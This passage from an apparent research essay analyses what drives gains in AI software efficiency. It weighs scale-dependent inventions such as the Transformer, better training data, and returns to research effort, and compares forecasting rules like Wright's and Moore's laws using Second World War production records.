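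The gains also overlap. Multiplying them together, including the gain from adopting the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over the older design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Four later changes together contributed a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 that multiplication predicts. The MIT researchers suspect that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did alongside other parts from its time, so testing each new part separately exaggerates its value. Multiplying the gains that companies report for individual improvements risks the same error.

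Published estimates for other improvements, including better data, raise the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 in the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Before the Transformer, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The fitted exponent for the loss above a floor of 1.9 was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

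This small difference has a large effect. To halve the excess loss, each design needs the following increase in compute:

LSTM: 2^(1/0.067) ≈ 31,000 times

Transformer: 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times

Every time the excess loss halves, the Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 31,000 ÷ 1,700, or about 18. At an excess loss of 3.4, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. If both curves continue, it needs about 140 times as much at an excess loss of 1.7 and about 2,600 times as much at 0.85. The compute-equivalent gain then rises from 7.9 to about 2,600 with no change to the Transformer. A gain that changes with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent.

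The researchers found one other large gain that depends on scale, from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that the amount of data should grow about as fast as the model. Following the old advice wastes little compute in small runs but more as runs get larger. By the MIT researchers' formula, correcting the mistake reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and by a factor of about 46 at 10²⁵.

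Extending all the curves to the 2023 budget gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that save about the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Reaching 22,000 would take another factor of 6.5, which the researchers suggest could come from better data, many small innovations they did not test, or errors in their exponents.

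If this account is right, the smooth trend in software efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came mostly from one rare invention and one corrected mistake, both of which became more valuable as training runs grew. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that training runs will keep growing or that someone will make another discovery of similar size in time, and there is no evidence in the record that such discoveries come at regular intervals.

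### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer trains a larger model every year, increasing compute 4.1-fold each time, the historical rate for notable models. Every model has the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

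The MIT researchers got the figure of 0 percent by assuming that the advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2-fold, a value they took from published estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this advantage grows with scale. One puts it at 7-fold at 10²² operations, and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰. If they are right, efficiency compared with dense Transformers would also grow with scale, and scale-dependent gains would explain even more of past progress.

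Forecasters can measure effective compute against either LSTMs or dense Transformers, as long as they use the scaling law for the same architecture. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute grows by 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7-fold a year, and with an exponent of 0.067 the excess loss falls by about 12 percent. Measured against dense Transformers, it grows 4.1-fold a year, and with an exponent of 0.093 the excess loss also falls by about 12 percent. Combining the 6.7-fold growth with the Transformer's exponent overstates the fall, at 16 percent, because this counts the Transformer's better scaling twice.

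The gain of 63 percent a year also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled every year, efficiency compared with LSTMs would grow by about 28 percent a year, and if training runs stopped growing, this efficiency gain would stop immediately. So this part of g, the number of efficiency doublings per year, depends on b, the number of budget doublings. That supports the effort view, with spending on training runs as the effort.

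In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes concludes that the well-known estimate of threefold progress a year is mostly an artefact of this effect. A commenter on the post objects that the data include models trained with different amounts of compute at about the same date, so a good fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter concedes that the result is noisy because date and compute are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues avoid the question in their newer estimate, which uses benchmark scores, by assuming that better software adds equally to capability at every level of compute.

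### How far can the curves be trusted?

The largest training runs in the MIT experiments used around 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude fewer than the 2023 budget. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. It is even longer for LSTMs, because a 3,360-fold Transformer advantage means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2023 Transformer, over eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiments used.

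Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller and 25 percent larger than they had measured. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the resulting curves no longer passed through the measured losses. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the share due to them is more certain than the total.

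These tests still assume that both curves remain straight on a logarithmic scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The MIT researchers concede that LSTMs might have scaled better with different settings.

Extrapolating the curves only as far as 2017 compute levels gives the Transformer a 77-fold advantage. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 60-fold, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The curves may therefore overestimate the advantage somewhat, but in 2017 it was clearly much larger than the 7.9-fold measured at small scale. Nobody has tested the curves this way at the scale of 2023, because nobody trains LSTMs that large.

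Sanderson and colleagues also looked for scale dependence in smaller inventions, using versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two techniques that they expected to help only at scale had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one, where a gain below 1 means that the technique wasted compute. The improvement with size fits scale dependence, but neither technique saved compute in either model. Together, three techniques that they expected to help at every scale cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Either those savings shrink with scale or the measurements are noisy, since the runs covered 50,000 training steps and full training takes about 600,000.

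In his summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) guesses that inventions that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain. Nearly all the inventions of this kind that he found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the Chicago and MIT studies agree mainly about a single invention.

The MIT study's small-scale results are also harder to reconcile with the 1.6-fold yearly gain that Gundlach estimated from a contest to train a small model. An earlier version of the results gave almost the same rate at that scale for 2012 to 2023, but most of that gain came from adopting the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, after that switch, those earlier results imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the contest implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's techniques work only on small models, and that the MIT study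 missed some innovations. Progress without larger training runs may therefore be faster than the MIT experiments suggest.

Researchers might also work on different problems if training runs stopped growing. Sanderson and colleagues expect them to concentrate on techniques that save compute at any scale. While compute was growing fast, researchers had more to gain from inventions that used it, so past progress may understate what they could do with a fixed amount of compute. The weak claim relies on this kind of response, though nobody knows how much progress such research would produce.

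### The case for better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though their designs are almost identical. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. Now they also pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate text for the tasks they care about. Millidge had no detailed evidence and proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

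In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model-building recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different text collections are hard to compare. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

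Patel and Han describe these gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. The compute savings, however, overlap much more. Changing both data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. Once the data had improved, the better recipe added only about 25 percent more.

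This is more direct evidence for the importance of data than Millidge had, but it may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that is right, the 12-fold saving from data also depends on scale, but it shrinks as compute grows, while the Transformer's saving increases.

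The choice of benchmarks can also affect how the collections rank. Models trained on one of them, the Pile, which contains scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the 2019 web text. But the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so a programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

The experiment probably underestimates the recipes' contribution as well. Many innovations in model design keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory. They save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ operations, but without them developers could not make good use of much more compute.

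Before Patel and Han published their results, Gundlach had argued against the view that most progress comes from data. People who replicated GPT-2 with newer web text needed 3 to 10 times fewer tokens than OpenAI had used. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same small dataset about ten times, and some of the saving came from training once on a larger dataset. Gundlach estimated that better text alone accounted for a factor of two to four. He accepts that data may matter more for specialised benchmarks, such as advanced mathematics.

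Repeating training text is unlikely to explain Patel and Han's result. At 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection contains 9 billion, so the run wouldn't need to repeat any. Better text therefore seems to have saved more compute than Gundlach allowed for, at least for small models on these benchmarks.

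If data explains most of the gains, software could keep improving without larger training runs, though this would still take effort. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same public archive of web pages. Developers can improve a fixed archive only so far by filtering it, and after that they need new text. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from the large AI developers. He thinks developers' spending on such data could plausibly be growing as fast as their spending on compute, at three- to fourfold a year, but says he lacks the figures to show it.

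### A cheaper GPT-2

Byrnes divides the gains among several causes and checks the result against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. For $73, nanochat trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

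Software and data together account for a 100-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the example shows his account is possible but doesn't test it. He also says he is far from an expert on the subject.

Byrnes guesses that, excluding the Transformer itself, learning methods for larger models have improved about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. A commenter objects that the MIT study Byrnes relies on tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and that it omitted the optimiser Muon, which roughly halves the compute needed. Another commenter, who claims to be one of the study's authors, replies that the study covers only innovations up to mid-2023, which excludes Muon and several others on the list.

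Byrnes expects better use of hardware to reach a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than fully busy. In figures that the first commenter collected, large training runs between 2019 and 2025 achieved 30 to 55 percent of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend. As developers connect more chips, moving data between them takes more time, so engineers have to keep improving the software just to maintain the same percentage. This work does not appear in measures of software efficiency because the percentage stays about the same.

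None of these accounts fully covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be scale-dependent too, because a model has to solve some problems on its own before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the gain grows with compute. Ho says capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. Developers can therefore still make progress when training runs grow slowly, but Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

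## How much research does each further gain take?

People had to work for the software gains, whatever mix of inventions and better data produced them. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation relating research to its results. He wanted to explain productivity growth in whole economies, but others have since applied it to chips, farming, medicine and AI software.

### The idea-production equation

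Let S be software efficiency and W the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of S = θ × W^λ ÷ S^δ

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent δ describes how quickly research gets harder. If δ is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

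Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that the equation also covers growth that doesn't depend on effort. If λ and δ are both zero, efficiency grows at the rate θ regardless of effort, which is the strong claim of the trend view. The effort view holds that both exponents are above zero. The trend view's weak claim is compatible with this, as long as W keeps growing on schedule.

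For S to grow at a constant rate, W^λ has to grow as fast as S^δ. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of W, and the second at δ times the growth rate of S. Setting the two equal gives the steady state:

growth rate of S = r × growth rate of W, with r = λ/δ

Economists call r the returns to research effort. If effort doubles every year, software efficiency doubles every year when r is 1 and every two years when r is 0.5.

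If effort stops growing, S^δ rises by the same amount each year, and the equation becomes

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + δnt)^(1/δ)

where n is the growth rate at the moment effort levels off. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every year, so n is ln 2, or 0.69. With δ = 1, the next doubling takes 1.4 years, the one after that 2.9 years, and the third 5.8 years. Progress slows but never stops.

| Efficiency, as a multiple of its starting value | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
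|---|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing | 2.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Effort stays constant, δ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Effort stays constant, δ = 1 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Effort stays constant, δ = 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

After one year the four cases are still close together, and estimates of software efficiency are too rough to tell them apart. After ten years the cases differ enormously. Forecasters can work out r from a period of steady growth, but not δ, because every pair of exponents with the same ratio produces the same trend. Even an exact value of r would therefore not be enough to predict how quickly progress would slow.

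If effort keeps growing but more slowly, efficiency growth settles at a lower steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses this equation with experiment compute as the only form of effort. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of software efficiency. Because compute has been growing so fast, efficiency growth would take only months to move halfway to its new rate, or slightly longer after a slowdown.

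### What AI companies put in

The best public data on effort come from OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that its staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year, from 2022 to 2025. An online comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, assumes that staff double every year. It sets λ at 0.7 to allow for the difficulty of dividing up research, so the output of their labour grows only 1.6-fold a year (2^0.7).

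Total staff is a rough measure of research staff. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a fast increase in job postings for "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling and promoting products. If sales teams have grown faster than research teams, the figure of 2.3 is too high for research.

Pay is another possible measure, but it is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, around a million dollars for most researchers at leading AI companies, and over $30 million for a few stars. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracks 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records, finds that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. That gap has grown fivefold since 2001.

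If research effort is measured as spending divided by a typical income, as in Bloom and colleagues' chip data, a researcher who earns $30 million counts as 300 people who earn $100,000. This is reasonable if pay reflects what each person contributes. But if companies are bidding for the same few people, spending rises without more research getting done. Headcounts can instead understate effort, because they miss any gain from the more talented researchers that high pay attracts.

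Most of the money goes on computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of the research and development total. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

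Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar figures when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final training runs took an estimated 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. A company that can copy what already works should need fewer experiments, and MiniMax's figure fits that expectation better than Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. They also note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

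OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of it went to research and development that year, compared with almost three quarters of compute spending in 2024. OpenAI's research capacity therefore grew about threefold (4.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.74). Forecasters who measure research effort by a company's total compute will overestimate the growth in effort whenever the share used to serve customers rises.

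### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill combine labour and compute into a single measure of research effort. They give compute a weight of 0.67, so 1 percent more compute adds 0.67 percent to effective effort, and labour a weight of about 0.33. They base these weights on OpenAI's 2024 budget, because in a competitive market each input's share of spending should match its contribution. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts compute's share at 59 percent. The share rises to about 75 percent if the calculation covers only research staff, includes their company stock and counts more kinds of research.

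They put the continuous growth rate of compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and that of software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold a year). This gives

growth rate of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.95

By this estimate, each doubling of software efficiency takes slightly more than a doubling of effort.

The weights barely affect r, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. A compute weight of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a weight of 0.75 gives 0.93. The weights would matter if one input stopped growing. With a compute weight of 0.67, software efficiency would eventually grow 2.3-fold a year if only compute kept growing, but only 1.3-fold if only staff did.

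The rate of software progress makes a much larger difference. Epoch AI notes that threefold a year may be too conservative. Its best guess of tenfold gives an r of 2.0, and its range of twofold to 50-fold gives an r between 0.6 and 3.4. The figure of 0.95 is calculated from a few average growth rates at one company over about three years, including the very uncertain rate of software progress.

The calculation leaves out spending on data, although better data may explain much of the software gain. Millidge thinks it plausible that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year. If so, including it would change r very little, because compute grew at about the same pace.

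Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five other areas of software. They had detailed data for only one of them, the chess program Stockfish.

| Field | Data on efficiency | Returns r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 255 measurements | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | One doubling time (9 months) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | One doubling time (11 months) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90% interval) |
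| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | One doubling time (2 years) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | One doubling time (6.3 years) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
| Language models at OpenAI, 2022–2025 | One average growth rate | 0.95 | 0.6 to 3.4 (if software efficiency grows 2- to 50-fold a year) |

In the four fields with a single doubling time, the results depend heavily on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before they looked at the data. They measured research effort by how many people had published papers. Even the doubling time for logic-problem solvers is inferred from Moore's law's two-year doubling and a published remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. For computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.41, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.7 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill regard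 such values as unrealistic but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent alone.

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform, which is close to a measure of experiment compute. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 they found by fitting the full equation. The simple ratio is correct only in the steady state, and Stockfish was probably far from it. With the fitted λ of 0.39 and testing growing 23 percent a year, closing half the gap to the steady state takes about eight years. Efficiency could therefore grow for a long time faster than the growth in testing would sustain.

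Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI is also a simple ratio of growth rates. Effort has grown much faster at OpenAI than in chess, so half the adjustment would take about a year and a half with Stockfish's λ, or seven months if λ is 1. The ratio should therefore be less misleading than it was for chess, though three years is still short.

### How much compute did past inventions need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 inventions that went into training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, then added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in 28 hours, for less than $60 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

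Later inventions took more compute to develop. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute a dollar could buy rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also running more expensive experiments. A quarter of the inventions took almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run, though some of these still needed many chips at once.

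Barnett calculates that about half of the inventions would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow software progress dramatically. OpenAI spends billions of dollars on research compute, but that money pays for more than the successful experiments reported in published papers. Papers leave out most of the failures, and often the later tests that show whether an idea still works in a large model.

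Researchers may also have used more compute simply because they had it. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. So although Barnett's totals underestimate how much compute researchers used, they could overestimate how much the work required. He also didn't measure how much each invention improved efficiency, so the rise in compute per invention does not by itself show that research became less productive.

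### Is AI research productivity falling?

AI research productivity is almost certainly falling if it is defined as growth rate divided by research effort, as in Bloom and colleagues' study of chips. Research effort at OpenAI, as measured by Ho and Whitfill, grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency grew at a constant rate over the same period, research productivity fell by about two thirds every year.

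Software progress may have accelerated, for example when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, but research productivity would still have fallen. At 3.2-fold a year, research effort grows more than 30-fold in three years. If progress accelerated from threefold to tenfold a year over the same period, its logarithmic growth rate would only about double (from 1.1 to 2.3), so productivity would have fallen about 15-fold.

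The size of the fall is much less certain, because OpenAI was a young and fast-growing company, as Intel was at the start of the chip data. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose research has probably grown more slowly than its own. Ho and Whitfill expect a broader measure of effort to have grown more slowly, which would make r higher, but nobody has good data on how much compute academic researchers have used.

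The chip industry also got more out of each increase in research effort. Transistor density grew 35 percent a year while research effort grew 6.7 percent, an r of about 5, so each doubling of density took about 15 percent more effort than the last. With an r of 0.95, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 107 percent more. These figures don't show which kind of research is harder, because doubling density and doubling software efficiency are different achievements. But AI budgets have to grow much faster to keep the trend going. Chip makers could sustain their trend by doubling research effort once a decade, while AI companies have been doubling their research effort about every seven months.

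Hardware growth may also have hidden part of the decline. Davidson suggests that each increase in computing power let researchers look for ideas that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. If so, research would get harder more quickly once hardware stopped growing, and estimates of r based on the years of growth would be too optimistic.

Falling research productivity doesn't prove that effort drives progress. If efficiency grew at a steady rate for some unrelated reason while companies hired more researchers, research productivity would fall too. Ruling this out requires showing that λ is above zero. Erdil and colleagues tried to show this with Bloom and colleagues' data on the whole American economy, but could not (p = 0.13). Research effort and the economy's productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent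 observations.

For Stockfish, where testing rose and fell more irregularly, they found that effort does matter (p = 0.004). A model that included effort also predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better than one that assumed steady progress. This result could be misleading if people ran more tests when the program was already improving quickly. Nobody can do this analysis for language models yet, because it needs a series of efficiency measurements over time and researchers have only average growth rates.

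## What evidence would separate the two views?

The amount of testing done on the chess program Stockfish rose and fell over the years, so researchers could check whether progress did too. AI offers few such opportunities because spending, staff and software efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially over the same period, so a curve based on the date fits about as well as one based on effort. Economists who study manufacturing costs have faced this problem for decades, and records from the Second World War helped them solve part of it.

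### Why the two curves coincide

Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is a rough measure of effort, because people who make a product learn to make it more cheaply. Under Moore's law, in the general form economists use, cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much anyone produces.

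Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. Let c be the cost of a unit and Q cumulative production. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate h, then

c = c₀ × e^(−mt) and Q = Q₀ × e^(ht)

The second equation gives t = ln(Q/Q₀) ÷ h. Putting this into the first gives

c = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−m/h)

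If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate h and cost falls exponentially at rate m, then cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of m/h. Suppose cumulative production doubles every year and cost falls by 20 percent a year. A forecaster can attribute the 20 percent fall to the passing year or to the doubling, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

The forecasts differ once production stops growing. If the factory keeps making the same number of units a year as it did last year, its cumulative production grows sixfold in ten years, or 2.6 doublings. Over that decade, cost falls by 44 percent under Wright's law and by 89 percent under Moore's law. Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI's returns to research effort is also a ratio of two growth rates, so it cannot show that effort caused the progress.

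Falling costs can also raise production, because a cheaper product attracts more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer explain this in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), using a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose cost falls by 10 percent a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows by 5 percent a year on its own, and each 1 percent cut in price adds another 1.5 percent. Production then grows by 20 percent a year. A researcher who fits Wright's law gets an exponent of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and concludes that each doubling of production cuts cost by 29 percent, even though production has no effect on cost in this example. Better AI systems similarly attract investment, so a close match between investment and progress does not show which caused the other.

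### A contest between forecasting rules

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well such laws predict. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six formulas to each technology's data up to a given year, compared the predictions with what happened next, and repeated this for many cutoff years.

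Wright's law predicted best, but its advantage over Moore's law was of borderline statistical significance. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice between laws. Nagy and colleagues also checked Sahal's explanation and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the fitted Wright exponents clustered tightly around m/h.

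Wright's law also had an advantage over Moore's law, which needed only the date, because its predictions used actual later production figures that a real forecaster would not have.

One of the six formulas, also proposed by Nordhaus, combined the date with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When two explanatory variables rise together, many different weightings of them fit almost equally well, and a wrong weighting shows up only when they stop rising together. A forecaster therefore cannot tell which view is right by fitting one formula that includes both time and effort.

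*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, found that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Few technologies in the 2013 data ever had a large fall in yearly production, so the comparison shows how well each law predicts while production grows but barely tests them when it drops sharply.

### Production in the Second World War

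In wartime America, production changed for reasons that had little to do with cost. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Officials ordered what the armed forces needed, and a review board noted in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Output of many products rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production was less closely correlated with time. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.86 in the wartime data, compared with over 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry.

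Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience, measured by cumulative production, and how much with time.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Effect of doubling experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | −14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit, 523 military products | 0.8% | −4% | 60% |
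| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 0.8% | −7% | 54% |

In the first row, experience grew by 20.1 percent a month, and the estimated exponent is 0.217. Experience therefore accounts for 0.217 × 20.1, or 4.4 of the 6.6 points, and time for the other 2.2. Across the three datasets, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally.

A surge in production sped up the fall in costs, which counts against any forecast based on time alone. But if experience had barely grown, costs would still have fallen at perhaps a third to 60 percent of the actual pace.

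The time share includes ideas from other industries and better economic institutions, and it may include research, so it is not the same as progress without effort. Military research grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product. Some of what they attribute to time may therefore be the work of people outside the factory.

The estimates for contract prices are also fragile. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original figure. The estimates for hours of work held up better.

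Two cases suggest different answers about whether productivity keeps growing after production is cut. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours needed to build each car kept falling. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing cut production. At Ford, accumulated experience seems to have mattered more than the current rate of work.

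The comparison with AI is loose because the factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing, for example, froze the B-17's design after building 134 of almost 7,000. AI developers change the design itself, which is closer to research than to production.

### What should happen when effort changes?

The wartime study worked because production changed abruptly. An equally abrupt change in AI research effort would help separate the two views, since they imply different results.

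| Change in effort | Trend view | Effort view |
|---|---|---|
| Effort stalls | Efficiency keeps doubling at the old rate | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Effort jumps | No lasting departure from the trend | Progress speeds up, then returns to its old rate at a higher level |
| Effort moves to another field | Both fields keep their pace | The field that loses researchers slows down, and the other speeds up |

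The weak claim makes the trend view's predictions only for moderate changes in effort.

A stall is hard to detect in its first year because, under the idea-production equation, efficiency stays close to its old trend. A jump is just as hard to detect. If effort doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate, efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been, or only twice as high when r is 1. Published estimates of the yearly software gain range from less than twofold to 60-fold, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed.

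### Natural experiments in AI

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Previously, each new generation had used about 100 times as much as the last. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. In its rough illustration, spending $2 million on post-training cut the pre-training needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million.

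GPT-5 looks like rapid progress without more effort only if effort is measured by the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. GPT-5 is better evidence against the narrower idea that software gains require ever larger final runs. Even that evidence is limited, because developers were rapidly scaling up one kind of post-training, and its compute could grow tenfold every four months by one estimate that Epoch AI cites.

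A second case is the acceleration of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The best model that April, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127. Someone who extended the old trend would have expected about 140 by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. That error of about 14 points is larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

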